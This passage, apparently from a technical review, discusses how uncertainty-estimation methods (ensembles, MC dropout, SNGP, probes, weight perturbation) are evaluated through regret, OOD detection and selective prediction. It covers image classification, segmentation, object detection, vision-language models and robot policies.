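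Suppose the true probability of "cat" is 0.9 and the model gives it 0.55. The expected log loss is 0.62 nats, of which 0.33 is unavoidable and 0.29 is regret. The regret depends on the loss function. It is 0.245 for the Brier score, and zero if only the predicted label counts, because the model still chooses "cat".

*Epistemic Reject Option Prediction* (Franc and Paplham, 2025) uses this quantity to decide when a model should abstain. If abstaining carries a fixed penalty, the best rule is to abstain whenever the expected regret exceeds it. Under this rule, the model still makes a prediction for an ambiguous image if its probabilities are right, since no other predictor would be expected to do better.

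A model can't compute its regret directly because p is unknown. An ideal Bayesian model has a posterior over p, so it can average the regret over that posterior. With log loss, this average equals the mutual information. For example, suppose the training data leave two equally likely values of p for an image, (0.99, 0.01) and (0.01, 0.99). The model predicts their average, (0.5, 0.5). Its regret is 0.637 nats whichever value is true, so the mutual information is also 0.637 nats.

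Ensembles and MC dropout replace the posterior with a few networks or masks, which may all be wrong in the same way. If every member outputs (0.99, 0.01) and the truth is (0.5, 0.5), the mutual information is zero but the regret is 1.61 nats.

### Why each test has a different ideal score

As the first section explained, the ideal score for selective prediction is the expected loss, and the ideal score for OOD detection is a ratio of input densities that is high for unfamiliar images. Paplhám and colleagues add a third test, regret, for which the ideal score is the regret itself. Three made-up images show how these ideal scores can disagree.

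| Image | True probability of "cat" | Model's probability | Expected log loss | Regret | Density ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blurry cat or dog | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Clear photograph of a cat | 1.00 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.1 |
| Pencil drawing of a cat | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 50 |

Selective prediction should reject the blurry image first, because any prediction for it is likely to be wrong. When the test measures regret, the clear photograph should be rejected first, because a better model would do much better on it. An OOD detector should flag the drawing, even though the model classifies it almost perfectly.

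Active learning has another ideal score, which is how much labelling an image is expected to improve the model's predictions across all future images. An image can have high regret and still be a poor choice for labelling if few future images resemble it.

Paplhám and colleagues also built a one-dimensional regression problem in which they knew every quantity. One region had a rapidly oscillating target, another had few training points and a third had a lot of noise. They used each ideal score to reject a fifth of the inputs. The score for selective prediction rejected the noisy region, the score for regret rejected inputs where the prediction was wrong, and the score for OOD detection rejected the region with few training points. Of the inputs rejected for either selective prediction or regret, only 26% were rejected for both. For selective prediction and OOD detection, the overlap was at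 most 1%.

A user may care about both total loss and regret. Suppose a hospital wants to accept as many images as possible while keeping the average loss and the average regret of the accepted images below set limits. Paplhám and colleagues prove that the ideal score is then a weighted sum,

(1 − λ) · A + λ · E

where A is the unavoidable loss, E is the regret, and λ lies between ½ and 1 depending on the limits. Accepting an image adds A + E to the total loss but only E to the total regret. Regret therefore counts towards both limits and A towards only one, which is why E never has the smaller weight. With λ = ½ the score ranks images by expected loss, and with λ = 1 it ranks them by regret. In the table, the score rejects the blurry image before the clear photograph if λ is below 0.54, and after it if λ is higher.

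### Fourteen methods on CIFAR-10H

CIFAR-10H adds about fifty human labels to each of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. Paplhám and colleagues treated each label's share of the votes as its true probability, so an image that 45 of 50 people called a cat has a probability of 0.9 for "cat". They tested fourteen methods from the probly package on ResNet-18 networks trained with one label per image.

The table gives results for six of the methods, each scored by its own epistemic estimate. The OOD columns are AUROCs. The next two columns are normalised areas under the curves of log loss and regret against coverage, where 0 means an ideal ranking and 1 a random one. The last column is the regret area before normalisation, in nats.

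| Method | Near OOD | Far OOD | Selective prediction | Regret | Regret, not normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble of five | 0.902 | 0.929 | 0.495 | 0.478 | 0.14 |
| BatchEnsemble | 0.875 | 0.905 | 0.474 | 0.457 | 0.16 |
| MC dropout, rate 0.5 | 0.837 | 0.893 | 0.591 | 0.557 | 0.23 |
| SNGP | 0.816 | 0.852 | 0.481 | 0.370 | 0.12 |
| DDU | 0.899 | 0.935 | 0.479 | 0.438 | 0.16 |
| Evidential network | 0.861 | 0.891 | 0.058 | 0.153 | 0.81 |

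Of the fourteen methods, the deep ensemble ranked first at detecting near OOD images and second at detecting far ones, but eighth on regret. SNGP ranked twelfth on near and eleventh on far OOD detection, but third on regret. Across all fourteen, the regret ranking had a rank correlation of 0.18 with near OOD detection and 0.04 with far OOD detection. With so few methods, a rough 95% interval around 0.18 runs from −0.4 to 0.65, which rules out close agreement between the tests but not a moderate relationship. Random seeds don't explain the disagreement, because the regret rankings from different seeds correlated at 0.93.

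The evidential network's score was the best at ranking its predictions by regret, but those predictions were much worse than the ensemble's. Its accuracy was 90.3%, compared with 95.9% for the ensemble, and its regret before normalisation was the highest of all fourteen methods and six times that of the ensemble.

The appendices show that the aleatoric estimate ranked regret better than the epistemic one for thirteen of the fourteen methods, which is a more awkward result for the usual interpretation of these scores. The deep ensemble's normalised area was 0.450 with its aleatoric estimate and 0.478 with its epistemic estimate, and SNGP's were 0.338 and 0.370. Most of these gaps are small, but mutual information should have ranked regret better if it isolated epistemic uncertainty. DDU was the exception, with 0.438 for its feature density and 0.520 for its aleatoric estimate.

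The results also depend on the loss. When the loss counted only the predicted label, DDU had the best regret ranking (0.089) and SNGP fell to eleventh (0.888). Under this loss, sampling methods' epistemic estimates can't rank images on which every sample favours the same class.

### When regret and selective prediction agree

Selective prediction and regret ranked the methods almost identically, with a correlation of 0.96. This is mostly because, in this data, expected loss and regret put the images in nearly the same order within each network, with a typical correlation of 0.99. A score that ranks the images well by one therefore also ranks them well by the other.

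Training with one label per image helps to explain this, because it can make a network too confident about ambiguous images. Suppose a network gives its top class 0.95 on two images. If the true probability of that class is 1, the unavoidable loss is zero and the regret is 0.05 nats. If the true probability is 0.6, as it might be for an ambiguous image, both are higher, at 0.67 and 0.56 nats.

Paplhám and colleagues weakened the link on the DCIC datasets, eight image collections covering subjects such as microscopy, plankton and tree species. They trained networks on the share of votes each label received instead of on single labels, which reduced regret's median share of the expected loss from 59% to 37%. On one of the tree datasets, the correlation between the methods' rankings on selective prediction and on regret was only 0.25.

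DCIC also provided the clearest case of a good OOD detector that measured regret badly. With networks trained on vote shares, DDU had the highest average AUROC for OOD detection, 0.921, but ranked fourteenth of fifteen methods on regret, with a normalised area of 0.949, barely better than random. The deep ensemble had a lower AUROC, 0.790, but a much better normalised area, 0.513. DDU's density had also done badly at failure detection in experiments by Postels and colleagues.

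Paplhám and colleagues also used true regret to select images for active learning, which was possible because the votes were known for every candidate image. With one label per image, this gave lower accuracy than random selection on six of seven datasets. Standard scores from the same network did better than true regret in 79 of 81 comparisons. If active learning were the test, an exact measure of regret would therefore look like a poor measure of epistemic uncertainty.

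### Are votes the truth?

The experiment depends on treating vote shares as the true probabilities. With fifty votes, a share of 0.9 has a standard error of about 0.04, and some DCIC images have fewer votes. More votes would reduce this noise but would not correct mistakes that voters share. If most people take a small, blurry deer for a horse, a network that correctly predicts "deer" gets a high regret.

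The measured regret also includes errors caused by the network's architecture and training, not just by a lack of data, because the best possible predictor can be any function. The regret does fall with more data, as epistemic uncertainty should. In networks trained on randomly chosen images, the average regret fell from 2.19 nats with 2,000 labels to 0.59 with 10,000.

Paplhám and colleagues used one architecture per dataset and did not test ImageNet. This matters because *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh, 2024) found that methods often rank differently on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.5 or less on nine of the paper's thirteen tests.

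Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues (2026), in *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk*, object to using regret itself as the true value of epistemic uncertainty, because a model can have zero regret by luck in a region with no training data. Suppose the data leave two equally likely values for a target, 2 and 4, and the model predicts 4. If the target is 4, the squared-error regret is zero, although the data could not have shown that the prediction was right.

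They therefore average the regret over every truth that the data leave plausible. In the example, the average is (4 + 0) / 2 = 2. It is the sum of the variance of the plausible values, which is 1, and the squared distance between their mean and the prediction, which is also 1. The spread of an ensemble is at best an estimate of the variance, so it misses the squared distance.

Wizgall and colleagues tested 17 methods on regression tasks with real inputs and artificial targets, for which they could calculate this average. Most methods followed the variance more closely than they followed the full quantity. SNGP was one of the two methods closest to the true values, which fits its good regret ranking on CIFAR-10H. But the data were tables of numbers, so the result may not hold for images.

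### Can a method separate the two kinds of uncertainty?

Mucsányi and colleagues compared the aleatoric and epistemic estimates from the entropy decomposition. On ImageNet, the two had a rank correlation of at least 0.78 for all twelve methods that produce both. On CIFAR-10, the correlation was at least 0.93 for eleven of the twelve. They concluded that the two estimates captured nearly the same thing.

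Some correlation is unavoidable, because ambiguous kinds of image can also be rare in the training data. To estimate how much, Mucsányi and colleagues measured the correlation between human annotators' disagreement and the models' epistemic estimates, and found that it was at most 0.45. They also found a correlation of only 0.15 between the Mahalanobis distance and the output of an ordinary network. They therefore consider a correlation of 0.78 a fault of the decomposition.

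Paplhám and colleagues reply that the true quantities can be strongly correlated too. On CIFAR-10H, the unavoidable loss and the regret had a correlation of 0.87, so estimates that correlate at 0.93 may be close to the truth. The evidential network's two estimates had a correlation of 0.999, yet the network came closest of the fourteen methods to the ideal trade-off between loss and regret. NatPN, another method based on Dirichlet distributions, had a correlation of −0.625 and did much worse.

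The reply is convincing for CIFAR-10 but leaves the question open for ImageNet, where nobody has measured the true correlation. The figure of 0.45 doesn't answer it, because noise in the human labels or in the models' estimates would make the measured correlation weaker than the true one. On the DCIC datasets, the true correlation ranged from −0.16 to 0.68 depending on the images and the training labels, so no single value can serve as a limit.

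A better test is whether two estimates work better than one. By the theorem on weighted sums, a method with accurate separate estimates of the two kinds of uncertainty could reach every ideal trade-off between loss and regret. Paplhám and colleagues scored each method's best weighted sum on a scale where 0 is ideal and 1 is a random ranking. On the two DCIC datasets where loss and regret differed most clearly, the typical scores were 0.40 and 0.28, only 4% and 9% lower than with the best single estimate. Mucsányi and colleagues were therefore right that current methods separate the two kinds poorly, although correlation alone doesn't prove it.

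*Rethinking Uncertainty Quantification and Entanglement in Image Segmentation* (2026) proposes a similar check of whether the estimate that theory recommends for a task outperforms the other estimate. On CIFAR-10H, mutual information fails this check for regret.

### The same predictions, measured differently

An OOD result also depends on the formula that turns a set of predictions into one number, as the probly benchmark showed. In *Set-based v.s. Distribution-based Representations of Epistemic Uncertainty*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) isolated this effect by computing six measures from the same predictions. They used deep ensembles, MC dropout and four other methods, with ten training runs for each.

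Three of the measures treat the predictions as equally likely samples from a distribution. The other three use only the lowest and highest probability of each class, as the credal wrapper in the previous section does. Neither approach was better overall. The table gives averages over the six methods for networks trained on CIFAR-10.

| Measure | Uses | Selective prediction (accuracy area) | OOD detection, SVHN (AUROC) |
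|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual information | Samples | 0.981 | 0.766 |
| Wasserstein distance | Samples | 0.982 | 0.817 |
| Entropy range | Limits | 0.976 | 0.780 |
| Generalized Hartley | Limits | 0.982 | 0.830 |

The Wasserstein distance adds up how far the predictions lie from a central one, and the generalized Hartley measure grows with the number of classes that can't be told apart using the limits. Replacing mutual information with the Hartley measure raised the AUROC by 0.065 with the same networks. However, the Hartley measure needs a calculation for every subset of the classes, which is impossible for ImageNet's thousand classes.

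Measures can give different results even with two predictors and two classes. Suppose the predictors give the first class probabilities of 0.5 and 0.6 for one image, and 0.9 and 1.0 for another. The gap is 0.1 both times, so a measure based on distance gives both images the same score. The mutual information is 0.005 nats for the first image and 0.036 for the second, because entropy changes fastest near certainty.

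Selective prediction barely distinguished the measures, partly because the networks already made few errors. OOD detection distinguished them much better, but that doesn't make it a better test of epistemic uncertainty. Wang, Wang and colleagues had no true values to compare the measures with, so their results show which measure best detects OOD inputs, and that may not be the one that best measures regret.

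### What a good OOD score is evidence of

A high AUROC for OOD detection is good evidence that a score can separate the two sets of images in the test, but this performance may not carry over even to slightly different images. In tests by Mucsányi and colleagues, the Mahalanobis distance was the best detector of corrupted ImageNet images after they had tuned it on corruptions of the same strength, but its advantage disappeared with stronger corruptions.

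The AUROC is much weaker evidence of what a classifier has failed to learn. Paplhám and colleagues point out that epistemic uncertainty should vanish as the training data grow, but the ratio of two input densities stays the same. An ideal OOD detector would therefore still flag drawings after a classifier had learned to recognise them perfectly.

Many OOD tests can't measure regret, because they use images from new classes. A classifier of cats and dogs is bound to mislabel a house number, but so is the best predictor limited to the same two labels, so the regret for the predicted label is zero. Flagging the house number is still useful, since the system shouldn't classify it, but success at this doesn't show whether more training on cats and dogs would improve the predictions.

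A poor AUROC is equally weak evidence against a method, as SNGP's results on CIFAR-10H show. A developer who claims that a score measures epistemic uncertainty should state the loss and compare the score with regret on images that several people have labelled. When a classifier moves to a new hospital, for example, several radiologists could label a sample of the hospital's scans. The developer could then check whether the score is highest on scans where the classifier's probabilities differ most from the radiologists' votes, or only on scans that look different from the training scans.

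## Do the results hold for segmentation, detection and multimodal models?

Most of the evidence so far comes from networks that give each image one label, where a single network's own confidence is hard to beat at detecting failures. One small comparison found much the same in object detection. But in robot control, output probabilities do badly or don't exist, and scores from internal features do better. Segmentation and detection also have problems that classification doesn't, since a segmentation network produces thousands of uncertainties per image and a detector can miss an object completely.

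### From a map of pixels to one score

A segmentation network classifies every pixel, so it can produce an uncertainty map the size of the image, using each pixel's entropy from one pass or its mutual information from several. The map can show a radiologist where to look, but a system that must accept or reject a scan needs one number. *Better than Average* (2026) argues that rejecting only parts of an image has little practical benefit, because a specialist then has to review the image anyway.

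The simplest way to get one number per image is to average the map, but this makes images with small objects look more certain. Suppose two images of 100 × 100 pixels each contain a square organ, one with sides of 10 pixels and the other with sides of 60. In both, the network misses the outermost ring of the organ and gives those pixels an entropy of 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1, and all other pixels zero. The ring has 36 pixels in the small organ and 236 in the large one.

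| Organ | Actual Dice score | Mean entropy | Simulated Dice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 × 10 pixels | 0.78 | 0.002 | 0.86 |
| 60 × 60 pixels | 0.97 | 0.014 | 0.98 |

The small organ has the worse segmentation, but its mean entropy is lower because it has fewer uncertain pixels. The last column comes from a formula in *Bayesian Uncertainty Estimation by Hamiltonian Monte Carlo* (2024), a study of heart scans. It uses the entropy H to estimate how much of the predicted region S is right (TF), how much is wrongly included (FF) and how much is wrongly left out (FB):

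TF = Σ S(1 − H), FF = Σ S·H, FB = Σ (1 − S)H

Simulated Dice = 2TF / (2TF + FF + FB)

This score ranks the two organs correctly because it compares the uncertain area with the size of the organ. *Comparative Benchmarking of Failure Detection Methods in Medical Image Segmentation* (2024) describes other remedies, such as averaging only the least confident patches of the image. With several predictions, one can also skip the pixel map and use the Dice score of each pair to measure how well the predicted outlines overlap.

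All these scores can fail when the network misses a structure entirely. *IMPACT-Seg* (2026) averages uncertainty inside each predicted organ and in a band around its boundary, and counts a Dice score below 0.7 as a failure. If the network predicts no pixels for an organ, there is no region to average over, so the study leaves such cases out of its detection metrics and reports them separately as undetectable failures. Without that separate count, failure detection could look good even if the network missed whole organs.

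Smith and Ferrie tested how far results transfer between segmentation tasks. They used two driving datasets and three network backbones to compare a single ordinary pass with MC dropout, test-time augmentation, earlier video frames and combinations of these. They did not test deep ensembles. One pass was adequate for some uses, while repeated predictions brought large gains under the right conditions. But results varied so much between datasets and backbones that success on one did not guarantee success on another. Combining sources of predictions helped calibration most, but otherwise did not beat simpler methods.

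### Finding errors in images of blood vessels

*Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation*, an April 2026 study, did include a deep ensemble. It trained a U-Net, a common segmentation network, to label each pixel of a retinal photograph as vessel or background, and tested it on 20 photographs from the DRIVE dataset. The AUROC in the table measures how well each method's uncertainty separated mislabeled pixels from correctly labeled ones.

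| Method | Passes | Dice | Error AUROC | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One network | 1 | 0.736 | – | 0.08 |
| MC dropout | 30 | 0.763 | 0.722 | 2.65 |
| Deep ensemble | 5 | 0.771 | 0.833 | 3.90 |
| Test-time augmentation | 6 | 0.768 | 0.881 | 0.86 |

Test-time augmentation, here flipping the image and rotating it by multiples of 90 degrees, was best at finding errors. According to the paper, this is because most errors lie at vessel edges and thin tips, where a rotation can easily change the prediction.

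MC dropout's poor result is less certain. In another table of the same paper, 30 passes reached an AUROC of 0.838, about the same as the ensemble. The model's only dropout layer is also just before the final layer, which limits how much the passes can show, as it does in classifiers.

The timings are also hard to interpret. According to the text, five ensemble members took roughly four times as long as the MC dropout model, but the times in the table are 3.90 and 2.65 seconds, a ratio of about 1.5. Five passes at 0.08 seconds each should take 0.4 seconds, so the ensemble's time probably includes other work, such as loading weights. MC dropout could be much faster too if the program repeated only the last step.

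The most important omission is a single-pass score. The study gives the single network an AUROC of 0.500, the value for guessing, because it assigns that network no uncertainty at all. The entropy of its ordinary output would have been an obvious baseline, and another experiment in the paper suggests that it would have done well. The study compared rules for choosing which pixels to send to a person, including one that multiplies the uncertainty u by a factor that depends on the average predicted probability p:

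s = u · (1 − 2|p − 0.5|)

Uncertainty alone gives two pixels with u = 0.05 the same priority for human review. The combined rule multiplies uncertainty by a factor that measures only how close the prediction is to a tie. A pixel with p = 0.52 then scores 0.048 and one with p = 0.92 scores 0.008, so a person reviews the borderline pixel first. When a person reviewed 10% of pixels, ranking them by MC dropout's uncertainty alone cut the error rate on the remaining pixels by 14.7%. The combined rule cut it by 38.6%, close to the 43.2% that test-time augmentation achieved with the same rule. A single pass can estimate the added factor.

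Test-time augmentation cut the error rate by 79.5% when the system sent a larger share of each image, the most uncertain quarter, for review. This is impressive as a ranking of pixels, but no clinician tested whether reviewing scattered pixels saves work. The paper also describes thin vessels that the network confidently labels as background. Their uncertainty is low, so none of these rules would send them to a person.

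On two sets of retinal photographs other than DRIVE, the Dice score fell from 0.79 to 0.73, but the error AUROC barely changed (0.850 on DRIVE, 0.846 and 0.835 on the others). Strong artificial blur and noise reduced the error AUROC much more, from 0.765 to 0.655.

### Objects that have no score

An object detector returns a list of boxes, each with a class and a confidence. If it misses a pedestrian, there is no box to give an uncertainty score. Suppose a street contains ten pedestrians and the detector returns ten boxes, eight of them correct and two around lamp posts. A perfect uncertainty score would let us remove the two false boxes, and its AUROC over the boxes would be 1, but two pedestrians would still be missing.

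Detectors normally discard boxes below a confidence threshold, so lowering it may recover some missed objects but also let through more false boxes. *ObjectTransforms for Uncertainty Quantification and Reduction in Vision-Based Perception for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) lowers this threshold and uses a second one, on uncertainty, to remove false boxes. At a confidence threshold of 0.25, the uncertainty threshold kept 95% of the correct boxes and removed about 32% of the false ones. This approach cannot recover an object that produces no box even at a low confidence threshold.

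An ensemble of detectors can help if one member finds an object that the others miss, but a program must first decide which of the members' boxes refer to the same object. Classifier outputs are easy to average because they are always in the same order, whereas detectors return different numbers of boxes in no fixed order. According to *GroupEnsemble* (2026), the first study to use MC dropout for detection clustered the boxes from all the passes. If two people stand close together, a cluster may contain boxes around both. The average box then lies between the two people, and the spread of the boxes reflects the distance between them instead of the detector's doubt about either.

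This problem was severe in *Query2Uncertainty* (2026), which tested 3D detection on nuScenes, a driving dataset with crowded scenes. Deep ensembles and MC dropout did worse than single-pass methods in both accuracy and the quality of their uncertainty estimates. More passes didn't help. The paper notes that earlier work had applied such methods to KITTI, a simpler dataset with only cars, pedestrians and cyclists.

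Ordinary detectors also have no equivalent of the maximum softmax probability (MSP) for a box's position, because they give softmax probabilities for the class but predict the box as four numbers with no probabilities attached. Diet, Kassem Sbeyti and Karg (2024), in *Prediction Accuracy & Reliability*, studied classification and box prediction separately, using traffic images cropped to one object, which also removes the matching problem. Dropout placed after the network's main feature layers was an efficient way to estimate uncertainty for the class, but not for the box. The best place for dropout also depended on the type of shift, with the feature layers working better for rain and the last layers for fog and unusual objects.

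### A detector's own confidence

*Increasing Trustworthiness of Edge AI by Adding Uncertainty Estimation to Object Detection* (Hofstätter, 2025), a diploma thesis at TU Wien, compared four uncertainty scores using YOLO11n, a small detector fast enough for live video. The baseline was one minus the confidence the detector already gives each box. The other three scores came from an ensemble, MC dropout and an evidential method. Hofstätter trained the models on clear-weather street scenes from Cityscapes or KITTI and tested them on four other datasets, two with artificial fog or rain and two with more varied real scenes.

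The baseline came first on all four uncertainty measures, including AUROC and e-AURC. The evidential method was close behind, while the ensemble and MC dropout were clearly worse. All four methods found objects about equally well, so differences in detection accuracy don't explain the result. *Final Evaluation and Conclusion* (2025), a summary published by netidee, the programme that funded the thesis, gives the approximate frame rates.

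| Method | Images per second, Nvidia A100 | Images per second, CPU |
|---|---|---|
| One minus confidence | 750 | 21 |
| Evidential method | slightly below 750 | 19 |
| Ensemble | below 600 | 16 |
| MC dropout | 200 | below 7 |

Hofstätter copied only some of the network's components, following earlier work on ensembles that share most of their layers, so this was not a full deep ensemble. The frame rates are further evidence of this. The ensemble processed 16 images per second on the CPU, whereas running even two complete networks one after the other would have halved the rate to about 10. Last-layer ensembles had also done poorly at detecting classification errors in the benchmark by Hofman and colleagues, probably because their members share most of their layers too.

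The thesis is therefore good evidence that a detector's own confidence can beat low-compute substitutes for an ensemble, at least for one small detector and eight pairs of training and test sets. It covers only uncertainty about the class, not box positions, and provides little evidence about ensembles of separately trained detectors. In a thesis by Mielke at Heidelberg University, deep ensembles of YOLOv8 detectors were more robust than MC dropout on corrupted images and gave better estimates of epistemic uncertainty. MC dropout worked only with aggressive dropout in the detection head.

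### Why large models rarely come in ensembles

A vision-language model takes an image and a question and writes an answer. A model with seven billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 14 GB. An ensemble of five needs 70 GB, most of the memory on an 80 GB A100, and five times the computation per answer. Training is the greater obstacle, because few organisations can repeat the original pretraining even once.

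A laboratory can instead fine-tune one pretrained model several times. This takes less computation, but the copies start from the same weights and share any gaps left by pretraining. MC dropout isn't an easy substitute either, because large robot models are often trained without dropout (Lee and Har, 2026, *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models*).

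Researchers therefore mostly use one set of weights. Some sample several answers from the model, others make small random changes to its weights, and others read its internal features. Sampling answers is the easiest, but it differs from an ensemble because the weights stay fixed. The variation between answers shows how spread out one model's predictions are, not what another model would have learned.

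### Reading errors from a vision-language model

*Where Reliability Lives in Vision–Language Models* (Mann, Saravanan and colleagues, May 2026) compared several of these signals in three open models, LLaVA-1.5, PaliGemma and Qwen2-VL, which have between three and seven billion parameters. The main test was the adversarial part of POPE, a set of yes-or-no questions about whether an object is in a picture, designed to lead models to report objects that aren't there.

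A hidden state is the vector of activations at one layer of the model. For each layer, Mann and colleagues trained a probe, a simple classifier that predicts from the hidden state whether the answer is right. They then used held-out questions to choose the best layer. The probe closely resembles ConfidNet and other learned confidence heads. Instead of using an ensemble, they sampled ten answers to each question and measured the share that agreed with the most common answer, a score called self-consistency. The table gives the AUROC for separating right answers from wrong ones.

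| Score | Answers generated | LLaVA-1.5 | PaliGemma | Qwen2-VL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output entropy | 1 | 0.502 | 0.521 | 0.508 |
| Output confidence | 1 | 0.541 | 0.554 | 0.532 |
| Self-consistency | 10 | 0.782 | 0.808 | 0.793 |
| Hidden-state probe | 1 | 0.956 | 0.738 | 0.971 |

Output entropy was close to chance for all three models. The probe was far better than sampling for two of them and used about a tenth of the computation. How sharply the model's attention focused on one part of the picture was almost unrelated to whether the answer was right, although people often use attention maps to explain a model's answers.

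Confidence and entropy may have scored low partly because of how the study measured them. If the answer is a single word, sampling it ten times only estimates the probabilities that one pass already computes. At the study's settings, a model that gives "yes" a probability of 0.7 would say "yes" in about 77% of samples, and a higher probability would raise that share. Self-consistency should therefore rank single-word answers in nearly the same order as confidence, with some added noise. Its lead of about 0.25 suggests that the models often wrote longer answers, or that the recorded probability missed other ways of writing the same answer.

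The probe may also exploit a simple bias in the model's answers. Suppose a model answers "yes" to all 500 questions about objects that are present and to 200 of 500 about objects that are absent. All its errors are then "yes" answers, and a score that rates every "yes" as uncertain has an AUROC of 0.69 without using the picture at all. Confidence alone doesn't contain this information, but a trained probe can easily learn it. The probe's test set was also small, at a fifth of 1,000 questions. Qwen2-VL, with an accuracy of 87.4%, would get only about 25 of those 200 wrong.

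The probe's advantage was much less consistent on other benchmarks. Across three models and four benchmarks, the probe beat output confidence in 7 of 12 comparisons. With PaliGemma, confidence was clearly better on VQAv2, which has general questions about pictures (0.892 against 0.795), and on TextVQA, whose questions require reading text in the picture (0.859 against 0.806). The classification finding partly holds here, since confidence remains a strong baseline on ordinary questions but can fail badly on questions designed to mislead the model.

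A probe also needs labelled answers and access to the model's internals, and companies with closed models usually don't give that access. Their customers can still use self-consistency, and output probabilities if the company provides them.

### Detecting failures in robot policies

A vision-language-action model turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. The event to detect is usually a failed attempt at a task, such as dropping a pot on the way to the stove, rather than a single wrong label. The detector has to raise an alarm while the robot is still moving.

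*SAFE* (2025) trains a small detector on the model's internal features. In its simpler version:

1. Run the robot on several tasks and label each attempt as a success or a failure.
2. At each step, take the features from the model's last layer before it produces an action.
3. Feed them to a small network that outputs a number between 0 and 1, and add up the numbers over time.
4. Train the network to make this sum large for failed attempts and small for successful ones.
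5. Set the alarm limit from successful attempts that the training didn't use, so that at most a chosen share of successes would trigger it. This holds only if later attempts resemble these ones.

The labels don't have to mark when things went wrong. The paper compared SAFE with other scores in four simulated set-ups, with some tasks held out of training. The table gives average AUROCs.

| Score | Actions sampled per step | Training tasks | New tasks |
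|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest token probability | 1 | 0.558 | 0.616 |
| Variance of sampled actions | 10 | 0.713 | 0.708 |
| Nearest neighbours in feature space | 1 | 0.813 | 0.739 |
| SAFE, simpler version | 1 | 0.814 | 0.780 |

The top row covers only two set-ups because the other models produce continuous movements, which have no token probabilities. The nearest-neighbour score also used labelled failures, subtracting the distance to failed attempts from the distance to successful ones. The feature distances in earlier sections, by contrast, compare an image only with training images.

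However, sampling methods did slightly better than SAFE on new tasks in two of the four set-ups. Sampling also took less time than ten separate runs would. On one GPU, one model took 1.5 times as long to generate ten actions as to generate one, and another took 2.2 times as long. SAFE added less than a millisecond. Its main drawback is the need to collect failures, which can damage a real robot or its surroundings. The study included no deep ensemble, so it shows only that a trained detector can replace sampling.

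### Perturbing the weights of one model

Lee and Har wanted disagreement between models without training any more of them. Their method adds a small random matrix to selected weights of a finished model:

W′ = W + (σ / √d) · ABᵀ

Here d is the number of inputs to the layer, σ sets the size of the change, and A and B are narrow random matrices. For a 2,048 × 2,048 weight matrix, if A and B have 64 columns each, together they contain a sixteenth as many numbers as a full random matrix. The original model and four altered copies predict movements using the same random noise in action generation, and the variance between their predictions is the uncertainty score.

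The simulated test had 6,000 attempts in which objects or surroundings differed from those in training. The real robot had learned to pick up a green cup and was tested on a black one. That test had 30 successes and 20 failures. The table gives AUROCs.

| Score | Simulation | Real robot |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to clusters of features | 0.625 | 0.822 |
| Learned novelty of features | 0.736 | 0.948 |
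| Variance of sampled actions | 0.814 | 0.803 |
| Entropy of sampled positions | 0.843 | 0.716 |
| Variance under altered weights | 0.866 | 0.862 |

Altering the weights beat the variance of sampled actions in all twelve simulated test sets, which suggests that variation in the weights contains information that sampling actions misses. On the real robot, a score for how unfamiliar the features were beat both. That test had only 20 failures, so an AUROC of 0.862 has a standard error of about 0.06, and the order of the top scores is uncertain.

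The strength σ has the same weakness as the dropout rate, because it directly sets the amount of disagreement. Lee and Har chose 0.6 for the simulated robot and 0.1 for the real one. In a tuning test with 30 attempts on the real robot, σ = 0.3 lowered the AUROC to 0.40, worse than guessing. The method needs no training, but a user needs some failed attempts to choose σ. The method also needs several passes at every step, though two model versions were enough to reach an AUROC of 0.852 in simulation.

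### One robot policy against two

*Post-hoc Epistemic Uncertainty for Vision–Language–Action Policies* (Keller, Bloße and colleagues, 2026) directly compares a single-model method with an ensemble, which the other two robot studies do not do. The ensemble consists of two separately trained copies of SmolVLA, a compact robot model. The single-model method measures how well the training demonstrations cover a new situation. It uses the variance of a Gaussian process on the model's features, much as SNGP does, but leaves the trained model unchanged.

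With a single training demonstration at distance r in feature space, the variance is approximately

u = 1 − exp(−r² / ℓ²)

where ℓ sets how quickly familiarity fades. It is 0 at the demonstration itself, 0.63 at a distance of ℓ and 0.98 at 2ℓ. With many demonstrations, the calculation accounts for all of them together. Keller and colleagues tried one version on the features that combine the images and instruction, and another on the features just before the action.

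Each score was tested in three ways on ten simulated tasks. The first was its correlation with how often the robot failed each task. The second was the benefit of using the score to decide which situations to hand to a stronger model, on a scale where 0 matches choosing at random and 1 matches choosing with perfect hindsight. The third was its AUROC for predicting failures within the same task. The last column gives the GPU time needed to score 500 situations.

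| Score | Correlation with failure | Benefit of handing over | AUROC within tasks | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combined features, one model | 0.77 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.8 |
| Action features, one model | 0.75 | 0.51 | 0.61 | 8.9 |
| Disagreement of two models | 0.75 | 0.48 | 0.55 | 38.8 |
| Number of demonstrations | 0.82 | 0.52 | – | – |

One model did as well as two and was up to about 50 times faster to score. It was also at least as useful for choosing new demonstrations. After 75 requests, the robot's success rate was 65.7% with the combined features, 61.9% with disagreement and 54.7% with random requests. The results come from three training runs, so the combined features' lead over disagreement may be due to chance. An ensemble of more than two models might also have done better.

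Some of these tests were easy to do well on. As the bottom row shows, counting the training demonstrations for each task predicted failure at least as well as any uncertainty score. At the start, the robot had demonstrations for only three of the ten tasks and almost always failed the other seven, so a score could do well just by separating unfamiliar tasks from familiar ones. This also helps explain why feature distances look better for robots than for image classifiers. Failure and unfamiliarity mostly coincided in these tests, whereas classifiers make many of their errors on ordinary images.

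Within a single task, every score predicted success only weakly, partly because of chance. After some additional training, 44% of the variation in success came from differences between repeated attempts from the same starting position, which no score computed beforehand could predict. When Keller and colleagues altered the images, instructions or robot state, the score from the action features was better than disagreement for choosing which situations to hand over to the stronger model. However, the stronger model had trained on the same kinds of alteration, so the test favoured scores that could detect them.
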